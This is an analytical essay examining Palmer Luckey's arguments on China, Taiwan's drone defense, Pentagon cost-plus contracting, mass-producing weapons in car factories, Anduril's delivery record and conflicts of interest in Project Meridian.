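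Palmer Luckey's claim that Jensen Huang was fighting China by helping it has some support. Dellinger (2026), in *Palmer Luckey Says Jensen Huang Was Fighting China by Helping China, Actually*, points to 600,000 Nvidia chips sitting in Hong Kong because China had not let them in. But Washington had approved those chips for export, and Dellinger notes that Beijing could turn them away and still welcome more advanced smuggled chips. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). Huang says Nvidia complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026).

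### Stolen property and patents

In 2018 Luckey repeated, but would not stand behind, a figure of "something like $600 billion in stolen IP to China alone". It matches the top of a range from the IP Commission, a private American panel, whose 2017 update estimated that intellectual property theft cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. That estimate covered counterfeit goods, pirated software and trade secrets stolen by offenders in every country, though the commission named China as the worst. Luckey left out that the figure was annual and attributed all of it to China.

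The range is so wide because nobody knows what stolen trade secrets cost. The commission assumed between 1 and 3 percent of an $18 trillion economy, or $180 billion to $540 billion. Fake goods and pirated software add roughly $45 billion to $60 billion, so most of the top figure rests on the assumed 3 percent.

Luckey compared the $600 billion with spending on cyber protection, which would not stop a factory from copying handbags or an employee from stealing a design. His explanation for the low spending doesn't depend on that figure. A company that loses an old design counts only its own lost sales, and may rationally decide that better security isn't worth the price. If the design helps a rival's military, the country is also harmed, but the company doesn't bear that loss.

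By 2026 Luckey was more worried about what companies reveal in patents. "Patents are Chinese instruction manuals," he said at the Reagan Library. An inventor publishes a design in return for about 20 years of exclusive use, and Luckey complained that Western companies wait for the patent to expire while Chinese ones copy the design at once. He proposed many more secret patents, which would protect an invention without publishing it, and said that even a year's delay would be worth the effort. His argument is most convincing for weapons, because no American court can stop the Chinese military from using a design. For commercial technology, secrecy would also keep American engineers from learning from each other's work, and a company can't easily avoid infringing a patent it isn't allowed to read.

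He had discussed patents in 2023 on The Hill & Valley podcast, run by the forum's organizers. The notes to that episode, *Palmer Luckey of Anduril Industries on China, DefenseTech, and U.S. Policy*, list patents with AI and sensor fusion under the heading of exporting strategic technology to China, which suggests that he already saw them as a way for technology to reach China. Upstream's *America's Future with Palmer Luckey* (2024), a rerun, summarizes the conversation as stressing independence from Chinese technology. No transcript has turned up, so his answers on technology exports, a second Cold War and banning Chinese products such as TikTok are not on record. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

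### A smaller lead

In an episode of *The Axios Show* published in March 2026, Luckey told the defense reporter Colin Demarest that the American lead in AI was extremely small (Axios, 2026). His concern about China had also shifted since 2018, from who had the data to who could put AI to use first. Dellinger quotes him as saying that China has "structural advantages" because its government is authoritarian and can "push these things out much faster than the United States".

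This argument is better, because a lead of six to nine months means little if the Pentagon takes years to adopt a new system. But the lead that Sacks and others discuss is mostly in language models. Luckey says the AI in a fighter jet is radically different, so that lead doesn't show who has the better autonomous weapons.

He is also inconsistent about whether dictatorship helps. His June column in the Taipei Times, *Defense revolution is underway* (Luckey, 2026), tells Taiwanese readers that democracies "can outbuild and out-innovate autocrats and dictators". This and his claim to Americans could both be true over different periods, but each also suited its audience, urging Americans to hurry while reassuring the Taiwanese.

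### Arming allies

Luckey wants the United States to go from being "the world police to being the world gun store". He claims that Americans will not support another big ground war, even for a good cause. "I think that we don't have another D-Day in us right now," he says in Axios' *U.S. lacks the "will" for Iran ground war, Anduril's Luckey says* (2026), adding that this is "actually a bit of a problem". He argues that if America won't send troops, it should sell weapons to countries willing to fight for themselves. At the Reagan Library he said that a store has to deliver on time and keep things in stock, and that customers can also buy from China and Russia.

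Luckey cited Afghanistan as a country that wouldn't fight, saying people there "didn't really care much" to keep what the Americans had built. That is unfair to the more than 60,000 Afghan soldiers and police who died in the war. Afghanistan is also an awkward example to use in arguing that the United States should act as a gun store, since it had armed those forces lavishly. Their aircraft depended on American contractors for maintenance, and much of the air force stopped flying when the contractors left in 2021.

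Taiwan is the most important customer. Luckey told Robinson that China is building its military solely to invade and occupy the island, whereas American forces must be ready to fight anyone anywhere. An invasion fleet would have to cross about a hundred miles of water and land on a few suitable beaches. Taiwan could hide thousands of cheap drones and missiles around the island, too many for China to destroy in a first strike. If each weapon cost $200,000 and had a one in 20 chance of disabling a landing ship, Taiwan would spend an average of $4 million for each ship it stopped, while a large landing ship costs hundreds of millions and carries hundreds of soldiers. If Chinese leaders expect such losses, they may decide not to invade.

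Weapons have to be in place before a war to deter it. "You can't start working on bombs after the war has started," Luckey says in The a16z Show's notes on the founders' event. According to Luckey's column, Anduril has delivered Altius drones to Taiwan's army, connected Lattice to Taiwanese systems and signed up more than 15 new Taiwanese suppliers in a year. At a forum in Taipei in September 2026, he urged Taiwan to make weapons for export too, so that foreign orders would keep its factories going, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anduril founder urges Taiwan to expand defense production, exports* (2026). He also told Taiwan to "cheat", like the American revolutionaries who shot at British troops from the woods, according to the Taiwanese news report *拉奇籲台仿效美國獨立戰爭 靠作弊、不對稱作戰致勝* (三立新聞網, 2026).

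His main evidence is Ukraine. In an August 2025 speech at National Taiwan University, which The Free Press published as *I Saw the Future of War*, he said that Ukraine has no navy but had used sea drones to force Russia to pull back its Black Sea Fleet. That shows that cheap weapons can beat ships, but not that they deter an invasion, because Russia invaded before Ukraine had many of them. Ukraine also gets supplies by land from its neighbors. China could blockade Taiwan instead of invading, which would force Taiwan to choose between running short of supplies and firing first.

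The weapons must also work. *Anduril founder Palmer Luckey wants to arm the U.S.'s allies* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some Ukrainian operators stopped using Anduril's drones in 2024 because they performed badly. The drones were from the Altius family, which Taiwan has also bought. Anduril replied that it tests constantly, fails often and improves its products as a result.

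### Escalation and an arms race

A weapon that can only sink ships near Taiwan does not threaten mainland China. But Luckey also praised Ukraine's drone attacks on airfields deep inside Russia. If Taiwan could attack airfields deep inside China the same way, Chinese commanders would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and Taiwan would have a reason to launch its drones before it lost them.

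A slow buildup might also tempt China to attack before it is finished. Taiwan hopes its drone industry will be able to produce at large scale by 2030. Its deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, has warned that China could "launch something major" after the island's 2028 elections, according to Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (2026). This may be a reason to build faster, as Luckey would say, but even a faster buildup would leave dangerous years before it is finished.

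China can also build cheap weapons, and Luckey says it is much better at manufacturing than America. He told Gordon, as a warning about China, that two decent fighters will often beat a single excellent one. China might win a race to build the most drones. Taiwan's advantage is that it doesn't need to match China's numbers, because its drones only have to stop ships, while China has to land and supply an army. That advantage shrinks if China uses its own cheap drones to find and destroy Taiwan's launchers.

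### Washington's permission

An ally that buys from Anduril also depends on the American government, which can block sales and spare parts. Gordon asked Luckey how he would reassure customers who feared this. "I can't reassure them," he said. "I'm not willing to go to prison to sell you spare parts." His answer follows from his view that elected governments, not companies, should decide who gets weapons. He told Gordon he would even sell to North Korea if Washington asked.

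The Trump administration has held up $14 billion of arms for Taiwan. Luckey said in Taipei in September that the delay was hurting Anduril's business and that he had raised it with Trump (Focus Taiwan, *Anduril founder says he discussed Taiwan arms sale with Trump*, 2026). He had also spoken to Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. But he would not condemn the delay, saying that Trump was in a very difficult position (三立新聞網, *嘆美延後對台140億軍售「影響業務」 Anduril創辦人：川普處於艱難境地*, 2026).

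Making more weapons in Taiwan would help, and Luckey is encouraging it. Taiwanese factories could keep producing motors, batteries and airframes during a dispute with Washington. They would still need American approval to use Anduril's designs and software, so Taiwan would be safest with weapons it designed itself, which Anduril would not be selling.

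## Procurement and factories

The United States can arm Taiwan and refill its own stockpiles only if companies make weapons quickly and cheaply, and Luckey thinks the Pentagon's usual contracts pay them to do the opposite. Many large development programs use cost-plus contracts, in which the government repays a supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. In the 2018 Reagan forum interview, which Defense & Aerospace Report transcribed, he complained that these contracts encourage long schedules, custom parts, and tests that companies run because they can justify them, not because they need them. He said nobody at Oculus was trying to raise a contract's value to get "our government allowed eight percent margin on top", and the company hurried because it was spending its own money. He doubted that anyone could have built the iPhone on a cost-plus contract with government milestones.

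### What an overrun pays

At the Reagan Library in May 2026, Luckey said that suppliers on cost-plus contracts made more money if they took longer and used more material. For example, if the fee were 8 percent of whatever the company spent, a program that should cost $100 million but ended up costing $150 million would earn the company $12 million in profit instead of $8 million.

American law forbids that arrangement. *Contracts awarded using procedures other than sealed-bid procedures*, the statute on govinfo, bans any fee set as a percentage of actual cost, and *FAR Overhaul*, the government's current purchasing rules, repeats the ban. In a legal cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the two sides agree on the fee in dollars at the start. The table compares this contract with the banned version and with a fixed price of $108 million, assuming the government keeps paying for the work.

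| Contract | Government pays if the work costs $80M | Company's profit | Government pays if the work costs $150M | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of actual cost (banned) | $86.4M | $6.4M | $162M | $12M |
| Cost plus fixed fee | $88M | $8M | $158M | $8M |
| Fixed price | $108M | $28M | $108M | −$42M |

The company on a fixed fee earns the same fee whether it overspends or saves. The government's own description of these contracts, *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026), says they give a contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs". Officials can use a different cost-plus contract in which the fee shrinks as costs rise. If the company had to bear 20 percent of the extra $50 million, it would lose its whole fee, unless the contract guaranteed a minimum.

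Luckey's complaint is still partly right, because a company can raise its fee before it signs. The law caps the fee at 15 percent of estimated cost for research and development and 10 percent for most other work, and officials make that estimate when they award the contract. If a company persuades them beforehand that the job needs custom parts and will cost $150 million, it earns $12 million at 8 percent. If it discovers the extra $50 million of costs later, its fee doesn't rise. Luckey's 2018 remark about maximizing the contract's value therefore described the rules more accurately than his 2026 version.

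The fee can also rise if the government changes the work. Another $20 million of testing could add $1.6 million to the fee at the same rate, which is probably the best support for Luckey's complaint about needless tests. A delay without new work is less attractive to the company, since it waits longer for the same fee. But the government still pays the salaries of the company's engineers and part of its overheads during the delay, so a company with no other work for them may have little reason to finish quickly.

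Cutting costs can also reduce what a contractor earns on later orders. Luckey told Robinson, in the Hoover Institution transcript, that a contractor who turns a $6 million product into a $3 million one is "literally just losing money". With an 8 percent fee, it would earn $240,000 on each future unit instead of $480,000. Fixed prices don't fully solve this, because a supplier without competitors often has to show the Pentagon its costs when negotiating the next batch. If it has become more efficient, officials will push the price down.

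### When a fixed price goes wrong

The case for cost-plus is strongest when nobody knows what a design will cost. Say a program is equally likely to cost $100 million or $150 million. A company that wants to make $8 million on average has to bid $133 million, which is also what the government would pay on average under cost-plus. A fixed price saves money only if it makes the company work more efficiently, and a company that fears a ruinous loss will bid higher still. *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), likewise says that a fixed price necessarily includes an allowance for risk.

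Companies also bid too low. In 2011 Boeing won a contract to develop the KC-46, an Air Force refueling tanker, from its 767 airliner. The contract capped the government's share of the development cost at about $4.9 billion, and Boeing had to pay anything above that. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the program. The risk had looked manageable because airlines had flown the 767 for almost 30 years, but Boeing had trouble with the wiring, the fuel system and the cameras that operators use to guide the refueling boom.

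Taxpayers avoided most of that bill, but the Air Force still had to deal with the problems. It received its first tanker in January 2019, well behind schedule, and in 2025 it did not expect the redesigned cameras until 2027. Boeing could survive the losses, though its executives have since said they want no more fixed-price development deals. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt halfway through and left the Air Force with no tanker.

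Luckey wants companies to finish a product before they sell it. He could cite the tanker in support, since Boeing promised a price for an aircraft it had not yet designed.

Official policy has moved partway toward Luckey's position. *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), President Trump's order of 30 April, made fixed prices the default. The head of the Pentagon, or a political appointee acting for him, must approve most contracts above $100 million that don't have fixed prices. According to Wiley, this rule applies to new solicitations from 15 July, and officials have until July 2027 to justify existing contracts that had at least 18 months left to run. But the order exempts research and pre-production development from this approval. This makes sense after the KC-46, but the exemption covers the stage at which a company would have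 invented the iPhone in Luckey's example.

### Building first and selling afterwards

Luckey calls Anduril a "defense product company" rather than a contractor. It decides what to build, pays for the development and offers the government a finished product at a set price. Anduril's investors lose money if the product is late or nobody wants it, but the company keeps the savings if its engineers find a cheaper way to make it. Luckey told Robinson that Anduril makes a profit of about 40 percent on its most mature products while charging a tenth of what competitors do.

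He added that Anduril therefore earns more than those competitors in dollars as well as in percentage terms. That is unlikely to be true of each item sold. If a rival charges $1 million, including an 8 percent fee on its costs, it makes about $74,000. Anduril would charge $100,000 and make $40,000, so it would have to sell nearly twice as many to earn more. The buyer would still save money if the two products did the same job, but Luckey didn't name the products, and the figures are his own. He also said that Anduril puts all its revenue into research and development. He must have meant its profits, because it also has to pay to make its products.

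A bigger problem with the iPhone comparison is that Apple has hundreds of millions of possible customers, while Anduril's main one is the Pentagon. Luckey acknowledged this in a lecture at West Point that Defence Connect's *Stop building the Batmobile* quotes at length. He said a consumer company that improves its product can double its sales overnight, but a military buyer may not plan to buy that kind of equipment again for ten years. He tells his engineers not to build the Batmobile, meaning something impressive that has no customer. So even a self-funded company has to guess what officials will want, and it has a strong incentive to lobby them to buy what it has built.

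The Pentagon also loses some protection against overcharging when it stops looking at a supplier's costs. That matters little if several companies offer similar drones, because they have to compete on price, but a company that is the only source of a part doesn't face that pressure. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 parts sold by TransDigm, an aircraft parts maker, and found that the company had earned excessive profits on 46 of them. Anduril could sell a first batch at a low price and charge more for later ones, once the military had trained on its equipment and connected everything to Lattice, Anduril's software.

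Luckey doesn't want all procurement to work this way. He told Robinson that he could not spend $14 billion on a nuclear aircraft carrier and hope the Navy bought it, since he could not sell it to anyone else. He also excepted nuclear weapons and some defenses against biological weapons, where a private laboratory might profit from the threat it was studying.

### Missiles from car factories

Luckey's argument about factories concerns quantity more than price. At West Point he said that the military was firing some critical missiles thousands of times faster than companies could make them. Morgan reports that during Hegseth's visit to Anduril in December 2025, Luckey said the company had designed many of its systems for the machines and skills of the car industry. He went further in his September 2026 interview with the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which Terrill quotes,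 saying that missiles should be suitable for car factories and aircraft for tractor factories, as they were in the Second World War.

Designers would have to start with what those factories can do. An aerospace company may carve a part from a solid block of metal or bake a carbon-fiber skin for hours, while a car plant presses sheet metal into shape and joins the pieces in seconds. At West Point, Luckey gave the examples of the steel's thickness, its heat treatment, how workers fasten it and how tightly a press can bend it in one stroke. Engineers can also use parts that someone already makes. Anduril used a business-jet engine in its Fury drone, a jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The company avoided developing a new engine, but the drone lacks a crewed fighter's supersonic speed.

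Luckey admits that the wartime aircraft were heavier and performed worse. A hypothetical one-ton cruise missile carries 250 kilograms of fuel and can fly 1,000 kilometers. If thicker metal adds 50 kilograms and designers remove the same weight of fuel to compensate, the range falls to roughly 800 kilometers. Commanders can make up for poor accuracy by firing more missiles, but they can't reach a more distant target that way. His approach therefore suits short distances, such as the waters around Taiwan, better than attacks launched from far across the Pacific.

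Luckey's history is partly wrong. He said at West Point that the bombers America mass-produced were not the ones it had designed before it mobilized, but the B-17 and B-24 both flew before Pearl Harbor. He also said that car factories remained car factories. Ford, however, built its B-24s at Willow Run, a huge new plant in Michigan. The plant completed only 56 in 1942, though by 1944 it was finishing about one an hour.

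His main point still holds, because Ford's engineers had to redraw the B-24 for their presses before they could build it quickly. Chrysler went further and joined five car engines together to power one version of the Sherman tank. The combined engine was so bulky that the tank needed a longer hull.

Willow Run also showed that carmakers' mass-production methods make design changes difficult. Ford's metal dies were expensive to alter, so when the Army Air Forces wanted changes, workers elsewhere often had to modify finished bombers. Drone makers in Ukraine may revise a design every few weeks. A car plant is good at making large numbers of identical drones, but these are less useful if the enemy learns to jam them early in the production run. Software updates can help, but some fixes require new hardware, such as a different antenna.

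A car plant also can't make everything inside a missile. To make a solid rocket motor, workers mix an oxidizer, usually ammonium perchlorate, with powdered aluminum and a rubbery binder. They pour the mixture into a case, let it harden for days and X-ray it for cracks, which can make the motor explode. They work in buildings set well apart in case of an accident. Warheads need specialized explosives plants, and the seekers that guide many missiles to their targets need delicate sensors that workers assemble in cleanrooms. Shortages of seekers have held back production of Patriot interceptors even when other parts were available.

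If Ford could press a thousand missile bodies a day but the country could make only 50 motors, the country would get only 50 missiles. Anduril has invested accordingly and makes rocket motors at a dedicated plant in Mississippi. Established suppliers are trying to modernize too. In *Aerojet’s president talks new approach to making rocket motors*, Judson (2025) interviewed Aerojet Rocketdyne president Ken Bedingfield about new manufacturing methods. Luckey's idea works best for drones and slower cruise missiles with small jet engines, which don't need a large rocket motor, although someone still has to supply the engine and warhead.

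At West Point, Luckey proposed a test for weapons needed in large numbers to deter China. The supplier would go to a factory owned by a company such as Ford or Caterpillar and train its workers for a week, after which the factory should start producing missiles. This is a good idea because it would let officials check a sales claim before relying on it. They would also need to check the supply of motors and seekers, and decide who would pay to keep tools and trained workers ready in case of war.

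### What Anduril has delivered

Luckey's favorite example is the Fury. He told Robinson that Anduril put $900 million of its own money into the aircraft and its factory, and that the aircraft flew 556 days after the company signed its contract. He called this the fastest development of a new fighter ever, then conceded that one from the Korean War might have matched it. The Air Force had chosen both Anduril and General Atomics in April 2024 to build drones of this kind, but the General Atomics aircraft flew in August 2025, two months before the Fury. Both companies had a head start, since General Atomics had flown a related drone and Anduril had bought Blue Force Technologies, which had spent years on the Fury's design.

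That is still fast by Pentagon standards, and Anduril did beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for the contract. But the Air Force was paying for some of the work before the Fury flew, so Anduril funded only part of the program itself.

The Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine for Australia, is a better example of speed. In 2022 Anduril and the Australian government agreed to split the A$140 million cost of developing three prototypes. Anduril delivered the first in April 2024, a year early, and in September 2025 Australia ordered dozens more for A$1.7 billion over five years. Here too, the customer's money was at risk from the start. Sharing the cost may be more useful than pure self-funding for products with only one likely buyer, since both sides lose money if the design fails.

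Anduril announced its Ohio factory, Arsenal-1, in January 2025, promising to invest about $1 billion and create 4,000 jobs over a decade. It planned to start production in July 2026, and by March it was preparing to open early. No public count of the aircraft built there has turned up, so its output is unconfirmed. Arsenal-1 is also a new weapons plant, like Willow Run, rather than a converted car factory. If Luckey's designs are as simple as he says, though, Anduril should be able to hire workers from Ohio's large car industry without years of retraining.

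Anduril's sales have grown quickly. In November 2024, Fortune put its military contracts at well over $1 billion. The Army's March 2026 agreement for Lattice also covers other Anduril products and can run for up to ten years. The Army may order up to $20 billion under the agreement but could buy much less. The agreement shows that officials like Anduril, but working equipment would be stronger evidence in the company's favor.

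In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Lattice had stopped working during a Navy exercise off California that May. It also reported that a mechanical problem had damaged a Fury's engine in a ground test, and that a test of an anti-drone system had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The newspaper said that some Altius drones, which Ukrainian operators abandoned, had crashed or missed their targets.

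Anduril replied that frequent failures are part of how it improves its products. That is a fair defense of the engine failure, because a ground test is the right place to break an engine. It is less convincing for the boats, since sailors were working near them, and weakest for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones in combat. The Altius needed more or harder testing before it went to war, though Luckey, who complained about excessive testing in 2018, may be right that contractors run tests they don't need.

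### Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth made Luckey one of the leaders of Project Meridian, a study of future battlefields and the weapons the country will need on them. The other leaders are Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Hegseth said the study would not write new policies. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, is helping to run it, and that the leaders will produce both a classified report and a public one. They have 120 days, until about 28 January 2027.

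Demarest notes that Musk's and Luckey's companies both have large Pentagon contracts. Their businesses also overlap directly with the study's scope, which *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes as running "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier", the space between the Earth and the Moon. Musk's SpaceX launches military satellites. Luckey told Robinson in May that Anduril's product categories included underground warfare, and that it had a separate showroom that only government visitors could enter. If Meridian's report recommends spending more on tunneling machines or underground sensors, Anduril may already sell them.

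This can be a problem even if Luckey acts honestly. He has spent nine years and a lot of money on the weapons he believes in and would probably recommend them even if he owned no shares, so officials would need to hear from someone who had invested in a different approach. Federal purchasing rules have long restricted companies from supplying systems whose specifications they wrote. Meridian is a broader study and may fall outside those rules, but a list of capabilities that the military "must master" could shape budgets long before anyone writes a specification.

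The best defense of his appointment is that people who have built new weapons know things that career officials and retired generals don't. Most weapon builders also work for companies that sell to the Pentagon, so excluding everyone who does would leave the study to people with less recent experience. Meridian's leaders also can't award contracts, because officials choose the suppliers and Congress controls the money.

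Dellinger reports that Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Luckey at the DealBook Summit in November 2026. In *NYT Columnist Thought He Had a Tough Question*, an admiring column for the conservative site Townhall, Vespa (2026) writes that Sorkin asked Luckey a question about Meridian from Wes Bryant, a retired master sergeant. No transcript of the question or Luckey's answer has turned up, and Vespa's praise is not a reliable record of the exchange.

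Luckey usually argues that elected officials should make decisions and companies should follow them. That would answer the objection if officials had independent advice, but two of the three people advising them at Meridian run or founded companies that could win the resulting contracts. The Pentagon could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the leaders' financial interests, keeping each leader out of recommendations on products his company sells, and asking engineers with no stake in the outcome to review the classified report as well as the public one.
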